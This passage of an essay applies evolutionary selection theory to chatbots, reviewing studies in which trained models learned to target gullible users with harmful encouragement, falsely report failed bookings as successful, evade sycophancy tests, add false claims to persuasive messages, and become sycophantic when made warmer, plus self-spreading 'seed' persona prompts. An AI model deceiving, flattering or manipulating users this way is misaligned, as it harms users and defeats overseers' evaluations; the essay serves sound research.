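A small reward for accuracy might not stop it from falling. With a gradient of +0.5 on accuracy, the change is −0.8 + 0.5, so accuracy still falls by 0.3 even though selection now favors it. Keeping accuracy constant takes a gradient of +0.8, but then length falls by only 0.36, and the company loses nearly two-thirds of the reduction it wanted. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection*, an online textbook chapter, describes such conflicts as trade-offs, in which a population can't move in every favored direction at once.

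Stinchcombe and colleagues point out that the equation covers only traits that researchers have measured. If they leave out a trait that matters, they may attribute its effect to another trait. Similarly, in the Arena's analysis of style, lists seemed much more popular until the operators also accounted for length.

Chatbots have no genes, so their G would have to describe differences that later versions inherit. Nobody has measured this table for a commercial chatbot. Experiments can still show whether changing one trait also changes another, provided the reward ignored the second trait.

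### Harm that the audience rewarded

A harmful trait can look like a side effect even though the training rewarded it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their paper came out five months before the April 2025 ChatGPT update, and the models were much weaker than today's.

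One study trained a chatbot in four settings. Some users treated the chatbot as a therapist and wanted support for a harmful habit. Others asked it to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. A third group asked whether to try something risky, and a fourth asked political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also told people with extreme political views that they were right.

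Simulated users had given these replies better ratings, so the harm came from direct selection. In a variation on the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions usually implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage their harmful behavior while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

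Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 100 random conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Company testers who talk to the chatbot as themselves might never see the problem. On existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

Williams and colleagues also found changes that the ratings hadn't directly rewarded. Harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others. When the researchers later asked a trained model to write out private reasoning before each reply, it usually used that reasoning to justify harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had included no written reasoning. Both changes are better candidates for correlated traits than the lies about bookings.

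In one attempted fix, another AI model removed problematic conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying but started to talk users out of their trips. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful therapy replies but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used no real users, so the experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it happens.

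El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, set up contests that were more like a market. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. In the version shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the model to stay truthful.

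GPT-4o then checked messages about products, candidates and stories that the models hadn't seen in training. The table gives the trained model's win rate against its untrained version and the share of messages with false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
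| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows, but some of the increases are tiny. Qwen, for example, wrote about four more misleading sales pitches per thousand. In the sixth row, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing that came from a different training method. Its election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

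The harms also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, training still made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric rose by 18–19% on average, relative to their starting rates. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Whether training increases those last two harms probably depends, at least in part, on what the audience likes.

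Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the persuasive style worked on humans, but not whether the false claims attracted them. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they may have chosen this one for the invented detail, rewarding it directly without knowing it was false.

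The researchers could separate direct from indirect selection by showing an audience pairs of pitches that differ only in whether they include a false claim. If the audience prefers the false version, it is rewarding falsehood. If it doesn't, but training on its choices still increases false claims, those claims must accompany something else the audience likes, such as a confident tone.

### Warmth and factual mistakes

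Better evidence for a correlated trait comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in *Nature*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. Nothing in these training examples was supposed to favor mistakes.

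The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse cases.

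Warm models did especially badly when users were sad or mistaken. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. A warm chatbot is therefore most likely to mislead people when they seem to need comfort or when a correct answer would contradict them.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but accounting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The error rates of these cold versions ranged from three points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the mistakes. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so the training data may contain some errors,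 but it would take many to produce effects this large.

Most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and all refused harmful requests about as often. A company that relied on those tests would have seen a friendlier chatbot and no drawbacks. The models evidently still had the knowledge but used it less reliably when answering open-ended questions.

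The link likely comes from the human writing that models learn from. People often soften or avoid hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant, so warm language may often appear alongside agreement. Training a model toward one could then bring out the other. Ibrahim and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't claim that every way of making a model warm will make it less accurate.

These results complicate the suggestion that OpenAI may have found a way to make a model warm without making it flattering. Warmth and flattery seem to rise and fall together by default, so the company would have to work to separate them. The dip and recovery in ChatGPT's emotional reliance scores fit this account reasonably well. In the equation's terms, a developer can add selection on the second trait. OpenAI hasn't published what, if anything, it gave up to do so.

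### A population that evolved bad arithmetic

Those experiments changed one model at a time. In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues reported in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* what happened to a correlated trait in a population with births and deaths. Each population contained 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which served as their genes.

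In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic problem, which combined two products of five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and output tokens were free. In the other, each output token cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the Claude model that rewrote the prompts knew how the market paid, and the agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't have planned how to earn higher profits.

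The researchers ran each market ten times. They also ran a neutral condition ten times, without money. In each round of the neutral condition, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The table shows the averages for the first and last rounds.

| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
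|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain most of this. Where errors cost money, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. At the starting accuracy of 37% it lost about 215 units a round, and at the final 94% it gained 70. Where tokens cost money, accuracy made no difference to an agent's balance, and the average agent lost about 209 units in the first round. By the end, the average agent still lost 60 a round, so the population was under pressure to write even less.

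Accuracy collapsed in the token market because Claude needs to write out its working to solve such problems reliably. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, close to the covariance in the earlier example. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition, so selection hadn't created the link. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

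Accuracy also rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it. That increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but ten runs can easily miss a real effect. Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't rule out mutation bias, in which Claude may tend to add instructions that make the next agent work more carefully when it rewrites a prompt. Such a bias belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the change between a model and its successors.

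If the bias is real, selection explains only part of the accuracy gain in the market that fined errors. Accuracy there rose 57 points but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection would have had to overcome the bias. The drop in accuracy, a side effect, is therefore better established as a result of selection than the gain that the other market rewarded. There is weaker evidence that selecting for accuracy raises token use, because token use in the market that fined errors wasn't significantly higher than in the neutral condition.

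The collapse doesn't show that markets generally produce useless agents. Customers rarely pay the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, and the researchers chose arithmetic partly because they already knew it linked accuracy to writing. They acknowledge that the design is "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function". The agents never traded or communicated, and the only model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

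A market that charged for tokens and also fined errors would be more realistic, and the researchers suggest one as a next step. On average, accurate agents used 443 tokens and were wrong 6% of the time, while terse ones used 160 and were wrong 90% of the time. If each token costs one unit, the accurate style becomes cheaper once the fine per error exceeds roughly 337 units. Below that, selection would favor the terse style even though customers penalized every error. Where customers can't recognize a wrong answer, as in much personal advice, the fine may be close to zero.

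### Prose that is hard to read

Training models on rewards that don't depend on users could also have side effects. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (October 2026) suggest that AI writing has become harder to read because developers increasingly train models on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. A checker can reward a correct answer even if a person can't follow the explanation.

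Their main study measures features that earlier research has linked to difficult reading. These include rare word combinations, long chains of nouns, long distances between related words, and leaving out "that" in phrases like "the report she wrote". The researchers collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. They compared the text with human writing and with machine-translated versions of it, which were put into Japanese and back to change the wording while keeping most of the meaning.

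All nine advanced models used rare word combinations more often than people did. They also wrote more sentences that pair a lifeless subject with a verb for living things, such as "the cache lies to you". Most models used more of the difficult features than the translated versions of their text did. In the Olmo family of open models, the difference grew from the base model to the version trained for conversation, and again in the version trained to reason.

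The study counts features that usually make prose harder to read but doesn't test readers, so it can't show how much harder the models' prose is. It also can't identify the cause, because the researchers didn't observe the commercial models' training.

They therefore ran a small experiment on a possible cause. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences, with a penalty for length. Many of the sentences were correct with or without an optional word. When there was no penalty for drifting from the original model, even a small length penalty made the model leave the word out almost every time, whereas people vary their choice with the context.

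The preference carried over to the word "that" in phrases the model hadn't seen in training. It appeared in only one of four types of unrelated construction, and only without the drift penalty. The length penalty directly rewarded brevity, so the correlated trait is the shift away from normal human usage. The experiment supports the idea that pressure for short answers can alter grammar, but Clark and colleagues present the connection to commercial training on checkable answers as speculation.

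Human feedback may push toward readable prose, since Arena voters favored longer replies. A company that relied less on user signals to avoid flattery might therefore also lose a pressure that keeps its prose readable, though it could reward clarity separately. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of features of difficult prose, so the trend is reversible, but the study doesn't show whether Anthropic intended this.

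### Whether side effects need a population

A single training run can produce correlated changes by the same mathematics as a breeding population. Suppose that two traits vary among a chatbot's replies in a bell-shaped distribution, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The exponential formula from the business-plan example then gives:

change in average traits = C × reward weights/penalty weight

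C is the table of the traits' variances and covariances across the original model's replies. If the variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8, the reward falls by 0.1 for each unit of the first trait, and the penalty weight is 0.1, the two traits' averages change by −1 and −0.8. These changes match the two-trait example, but the variants here are possible replies from one model, so the changes don't require any company to lose customers or go out of business.

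The models in the warmth-training experiment became less accurate even though they imitated a fixed set of examples, with no selection among replies. This probably happened because the same parameters affect many kinds of behavior, so training on one kind can disturb another. A developer with no competitors and no user signals could get the same result.

Side effects are therefore weak evidence that AI systems evolve as a population, but stronger evidence against the assumption that engineers get only what they aim for. Boudry and Friederich can accept this, since they describe breeders who controlled reproduction throughout and still got poisonous potatoes. The experiments also don't support Hendrycks's prediction of selfish AI, because an agent can give low-effort, wrong answers without any tendency to protect or spread itself.

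A simple comparison could show what the market added in the arithmetic experiment. One manager would start with the same 20 prompts, have Claude rewrite them the same way, and keep the cheapest each round, without balances or bankruptcies. If accuracy fell just as fast, the result would be ordinary optimization of a badly chosen measure. If it fell faster in the market, the way bankruptcy removes agents would matter too.

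Side effects could still be harder to undo when selection acts on a population. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder, so most of the original variety had disappeared. Nobody in that market kept old prompts to restore if the survivors turned out to be useless. A chatbot company, by contrast, keeps old versions, as OpenAI showed when it rolled back the April 2025 update, and it can retrain a model once it finds a problem.

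Competition could also spread the same side effect through an industry without companies copying each other. The five models in the warmth study came from four developers, and all became less accurate. If users everywhere reward warmth and each company responds on its own, each could end up with a less accurate chatbot. A similar decline across rival products would not prove that one company had inherited the trait from another.

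## Whether traits spread through a population of models

If chatbots on average become less accurate, users may have moved to less accurate models (selection among models), or developers may have changed the models people already used (redesign). The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to support his three conditions, can separate these two effects if each model's market share replaces its number of successors.

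### Switching and redesign

Suppose models A and B each hold half the market. A endorses users' false claims 20% of the time and B does so 40% of the time, for an average of 30%. Some of A's users then switch to B, so that A has 40% of the market and B has 60%. After that, A's developer changes the model in a way that raises its rate to 35%. The new average is

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 40% = 38%

If users had switched but neither model had changed, the average would have been 32%. Switching accounts for 2 of the 8 points and redesign for the other 6. In the equation, w is each model's new share divided by its old one, which is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B. The covariance between w and the models' original rates gives the 2 points from switching. A's rise of 15 points, weighted by its new share of 40%, gives the 6 points from redesign.

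How much switching and redesign each add also depends on which happens first. If A's developer had changed the model while it still held half the market, redesign would have added 7.5 points. Switching would then have added only 0.5, because the two models had become nearly alike. Someone who knows only the first and last figures can't tell these histories apart, and the equation gives 2 points for switching and 6 for redesign in both.

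The split also doesn't show why the changes happened, so Hendrycks and Boudry could both accept it and still disagree. A had lost a fifth of its users before the redesign. If its developer concluded that they had left because B was agreeable, and copied B's manner, competition caused all 8 points. If the developer was trying to improve A's programming and made it more agreeable by accident, competition may have had nothing to do with the 6 points. Even the 2 points from switching don't prove that users like agreement, since B might have been cheaper.

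They would also have to agree on what counts as one model. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, measured sycophancy in ChatGPT fell sharply. Most of that fall counts as switching if GPT-4o and GPT-5 are separate models, even though OpenAI moved the users, but it counts as redesign if ChatGPT is a single product. Treating ChatGPT as a single product is better for learning what customers want, because then only people who changed products themselves count as switching.

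It is unclear whether anyone has made this split for real chatbots. Doing so would require usage figures for each product and repeated scores on the same test, and companies rarely publish either. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, applies evolutionary statistics to engineers' design choices in real AI systems, not to users' behavior. He collected 935 experiments in which researchers removed or altered one part of a system. Removing a major component improved performance in 13% of cases, while only 1–6% of mutations help the organisms he used for comparison. Spiro attributes the difference to engineers' foresight. But all the improvements in the full dataset came from the 795 experiments that a language model extracted from papers, not the 140 collected by hand, so the collection method may explain part of the difference.

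### Model families on Hugging Face

When users switch models, their choice changes later models only if those inherit something from the ones that gained users. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, often records which model a developer started from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these records to draw family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members in five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. Other trees run to nearly 40 generations.

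The researchers treated each model's listing on the site as its DNA. A listing includes the model's license, the languages it supports and the task it performs. Pairs of models from the same family had more similar listings than random pairs did, as we would expect if descendants keep some of their ancestors' traits.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent, called siblings, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If each sibling randomly changed 10% of its traits, it would share 90% with its parent but only about 81% with the other sibling. The siblings must therefore have changed in similar ways. Fine-tuned models generally supported fewer languages than their parents, moved toward English, and had shorter documentation. Their licenses were often more permissive, sometimes in apparent violation of the original terms.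 About 15% of descendants had a different license from their parent, and a single ranking of licenses predicted the direction of 84% of those changes.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect market pressures, such as strong demand for products in English, and developers' habits. Their evidence concerns changes between parent and child, which belong to the second term of the Price equation. These changes also resemble the "developmental bias" that Godfrey-Smith's stricter definition of natural selection excludes. To provide evidence for the first term, they would need to show that English-only models have more descendants than multilingual ones. Their dataset includes downloads and family links, so researchers could calculate this for any trait in the listings.

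Software could also explain some of the similarity between siblings. About 30% of derivative models have documentation that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated", so two siblings may look alike because the same program filled in their pages.

This study didn't test how the models behave, which is a bigger limitation for the question of flattery. A fine-tuned model could keep all of its parent's flattery and change its license, or keep the license and lose the flattery. Researchers could run the same sycophancy test on parents and children from a few hundred families and compare the scores. If parents that scored 10 points above average had children that scored 8 points above average, most of the difference would be heritable, and models fine-tuned from a popular, flattering parent would tend to flatter too.

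Family trees also have gaps, because developers don't log every relationship and the trees exclude companies' private models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Laufer and colleagues mention two earlier lines of work on this problem. Horwitz and colleagues mapped relationships in a collection of 1.1 million models. Other researchers have tried to predict ancestry from the models' parameters, because models with larger parameter values tend to sit higher in the tree. This could help find unrecorded relatives among models that anyone can download. It would probably miss a model trained on another model's text, since no parameters pass from one to the other.

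### Training on outputs that people picked

Text alone can carry a trait from one company's model to another's. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, five models from four developers became warmer after training on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten. The researchers made the models warmer on purpose, and it is hard to know how much commercial developers train on one another's output.

This kind of copying spreads a trait but can also remove the differences that selection needs. Suppose A and B start at their original rates of endorsing false claims, 20% and 40%, and each trains on an equal mix of both models' replies and imitates it perfectly. Both will then endorse false claims 30% of the time, so A has picked up some of B's habit, but customers can no longer choose between the models on this trait. This somewhat supports Boudry and Friederich's argument that natural selection weakens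 when lineages mix.

The outputs that reach the public are often ones somebody liked. Midjourney, an image generator, makes four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset used to train other models, contains pictures that users picked this way. A developer who trains a model on JourneyDB is therefore training it on those users' preferences without collecting any ratings.

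Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this process repeats. A model produces K outputs, a user picks one, and the developer trains the next model to imitate the picks. The chance that the user picks a particular output is

exp(its reward)/(sum of exp(reward) over all K outputs)

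where the reward stands for how much the user likes it. If K is very large, the next model follows a simple rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward)

This is the formula from the business-plan example with β equal to 1. The developer has no reward model and doesn't train the new model on the outputs that users rejected. Training it to imitate the outputs users chose still has the same effect as optimizing for what made users choose them. The effects of successive rounds add up as they do in repeated preference training, so t rounds have the same effect as one round with β equal to 1/t.

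In the business-plan example, one round of retraining on the replies users picked would raise flattery from 20% to about 23%, ten rounds to 65%, and 20 rounds to 93%. Flattery would spread more slowly if users had fewer replies to choose from. With two at a time, ten rounds would raise it only to about 40%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that users' average satisfaction, measured as the average of exp(reward), rises in every round until the outputs no longer differ in reward:

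new average ≥ old average + ((K − 1)/K) × variance/exp(highest reward)

The variance measures how much exp(reward) differs among the model's outputs. Improvement is faster when some outputs are much more popular than others. The variance can grow for a while, as it does in the business-plan example until half the replies are flattering, but it eventually falls to zero as the model comes to produce only the outputs with the highest reward. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, the model can keep producing all of them.

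The proof for this closed loop depends on several assumptions:

- All users share one set of preferences, which never changes.
- Rewards have an upper limit, and the original model sometimes gets close to it.
- Each new model imitates its training data perfectly.
- The training data contain only picked outputs from the previous model.

The last assumption is the least realistic for a commercial chatbot, since developers also train on human writing. The paper therefore also covers training on a mix of original data and picked outputs. Average satisfaction still rises above its starting point, but the model is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the original data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the total, where K is the number of outputs people choose among. When people choose among four pictures, for example, the guarantee holds if picked pictures are under a quarter of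 the training data.

Their experiments used small pictures of ten kinds of object, with an automatic classifier in place of human users. When the classifier favored airplanes, the model was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another experiment, the classifier favored any picture it could identify confidently. This was not supposed to benefit any kind of object, but some became much more common than others because the classifier recognized them more easily, which is another example of a correlated trait. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the proportions of each kind stayed roughly even while the average reward rose.

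The assumption of fixed preferences is also doubtful for chatbots, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew less fond of warmth over a month. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people's tastes and the AI's output influence each other, which adds the risk that preferences themselves drift. Its text experiments use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Both papers follow a single model retrained on its own output, and neither includes competing developers.

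Even if a company ignored its own user signals, its model could still learn flattery from competitors' replies in public text if people mostly posted the replies they enjoyed. But people also post replies for other reasons. After the April 2025 update to ChatGPT, many conversations spread online because users found its flattery ridiculous. A model trained on both the replies and the complaints about them might learn that people dislike flattery.

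### Users who imitate more successful users

People also copy each other's choice of chatbot and the instructions they give it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied both from each other. Each user had an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini, and told it to put either the group or its own user first. The models wrote their strategies in advance as short programs, so the strategies could not be changed in response to what users did.

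The assistants played three games in which selfish choices can hurt everyone. In the public goods game, players either keep one unit of money or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and shares them equally. A player in a group of four gets back half of what they contribute. In a group of 64, they get back about 3%, so a contributor loses almost the whole unit even though the group gains. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows more slowly if they take too much.

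After each set of games, every user compared earnings with one other user picked at random, and might copy that person's model and instructions. The probability was

1/(1 + exp(−(other user's earnings − own earnings)))

with earnings on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a gentle kind of selection. A user copies someone with equal earnings half the time, and someone with the largest possible advantage only 73% of the time. There was also a small chance that the model or the instructions would change at random.

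The researchers ran the 2,000-generation simulation 100 times. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare is total earnings, scaled from 0% (the worst possible outcome) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Users with cooperative instructions, groups of 4 | Users with cooperative instructions, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
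| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups, and nearly everyone ended up worse off. In small groups, some cooperative users met mostly other cooperators and earned enough that others copied them.

Different models gained users in different games. In large groups, GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions ended up with 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. When small groups shared a resource, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, about half of them with selfish instructions, because even its selfish strategies rarely exhausted the resource. How a model carries out an instruction can therefore matter as much as the instruction itself.

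This simulation isolates the switching term of the Price equation, apart from rare random changes, because no developer redesigned the assistants. It shows that weak imitation can transform a population if it continues long enough. It also raises a different problem from flattery, where a user may mistake a pleasant answer for a useful one and better information could correct the mistake. The simulated users correctly judged which assistants earned more for them, and the harm fell on the rest of the group. Boudry and Friederich expect competition to improve safety when customers notice harm, but customers have little reason to leave a product that mainly harms other people.

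Willis and colleagues found similar results when users played more games in each generation. Stronger imitation generally left fewer cooperators, though large groups did worse throughout. The simulation left out brand loyalty, switching costs and every reason besides earnings for choosing a model. Real users also rarely see how well other people's assistants perform. The researchers present the results as a sign of possible risks, not a forecast.

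### Personas that people copy as text

Instructions can spread without anyone switching models. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a LessWrong post, describes a wave of chatbots that claimed to be conscious and talked at length about spirals and recursion. Many of their users posted two kinds of text on Reddit. "Seeds" are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in another person's chatbot. "Spores" record the details of a particular persona so that a user can continue it in a new conversation or with another company's model. Lopez thinks the chatbots often wrote this material and encouraged people to share it.

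If this account is right, traits spread on Reddit through text that users copied, and no developer had to train or release a new model. Prompts also passed traits from one agent to the next in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, but the researchers did the copying. Users keep their files when a company retires a model, and Fortune reported in 2026 that some ChatGPT users were building their own versions of GPT-4o.

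Some evidence suggests that the copying works. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5 and got a persona with the right feel about half the time. The check was informal and had no comparison, so an ordinary question about mysticism might have worked just as well.

The evidence that the personas spread from person to person is weaker. Lopez read hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts by hand, but gives no count of cases or method for choosing them. This sample would miss people who kept such a persona private and people who read a seed and ignored it. The post also doesn't compare how often people copied different seeds. In Lewontin's terms, the texts vary and copies resemble the originals, but nobody has shown that some texts spread more because of what they contain.

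Some of the evidence even counts against copying. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, based partly on how upset users were to find that strangers had posted what the users thought were their own discoveries. If GPT-4o led many people to the same themes, similar posts would show that the users had talked to the same model, not that they had read each other's prompts.

The timing also suggests a common source. Nearly all the cases began with ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. They became common in early April 2025, and Lopez blames an update from March 27 more than the flattering one a month later. This fits with the fact that the version OpenAI restored after the April rollback also dated from late March. Cases became less frequent in August, when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o.

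Later reports, all informal, indicate that activity fell. In the comments on *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, the moderator of a Reddit forum estimates that such posts had dropped to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who had tracked the original cases found only about half still active in December. Another commenter argues that GPT-4o's training must have produced the behavior, because new cases stopped appearing in large numbers once the model was gone.

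The decline doesn't rule out copying. Suppose each case leads to half a new case on average. If GPT-4o starts 100 cases on its own, copying will add 50, then 25, and so on, doubling the total to about 200. But new cases will still die out once GPT-4o stops starting them. For the spread to continue without GPT-4o, each case would have to lead to at least one more on average. The reported decline makes that unlikely for most of these texts, although users may also have lost interest for other reasons.

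Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* argues that we should look at how well the text spreads, not how kind the persona seems. A persona could sincerely ask for friendship while the text behind it harmed people. By analogy with parasites, the paper predicts that text that depends on a long private relationship should tend to do less harm, because a user who breaks down can no longer pass it on. Text that spreads through public posts or training data can do more harm, since the user only has to post it once.

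Douglas also predicted that distinct strains would emerge, suited to different ways of spreading, and wrote that if the personas still looked much alike in late 2026, this would count against strong selection. Reports that the number of cases fell don't test this prediction, because they don't compare the texts. He acknowledges that the comparison with biology is loose. People can combine pieces of text freely, a chatbot can deliberately rewrite a prompt to make it more persuasive, and developers can change the models the text depends on.

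One reader of Lopez's post objected that calling these personas parasites hides people's reasons for helping them. Someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and suffering may share its messages out of kindness. Another reader replied that the text spreads the same way whether or not the belief is true. That's fair, but predicting which texts will spread still requires knowing why people believe and share them. Any selection here comes from users' beliefs and sympathies.

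According to Lopez, users posted many of the manifestos so that they would enter the training data of future models. Lopez recommends that developers remove the manifestos from that data. This would give developers control over one way the text could spread, but they have less control over prompts that people paste into downloaded models.

Shared mistakes could show how much copying took place. Two users of GPT-4o might independently post about spirals, but they are unlikely to make the same odd misspelling in the same sentence. Researchers could collect dated seeds, group them by shared mistakes, and count how many later posts descend from each version. They could then give several current models the most and least copied seeds, along with ordinary prompts on the same themes. Judges who don't know which prompt produced each response would try to identify the personas.
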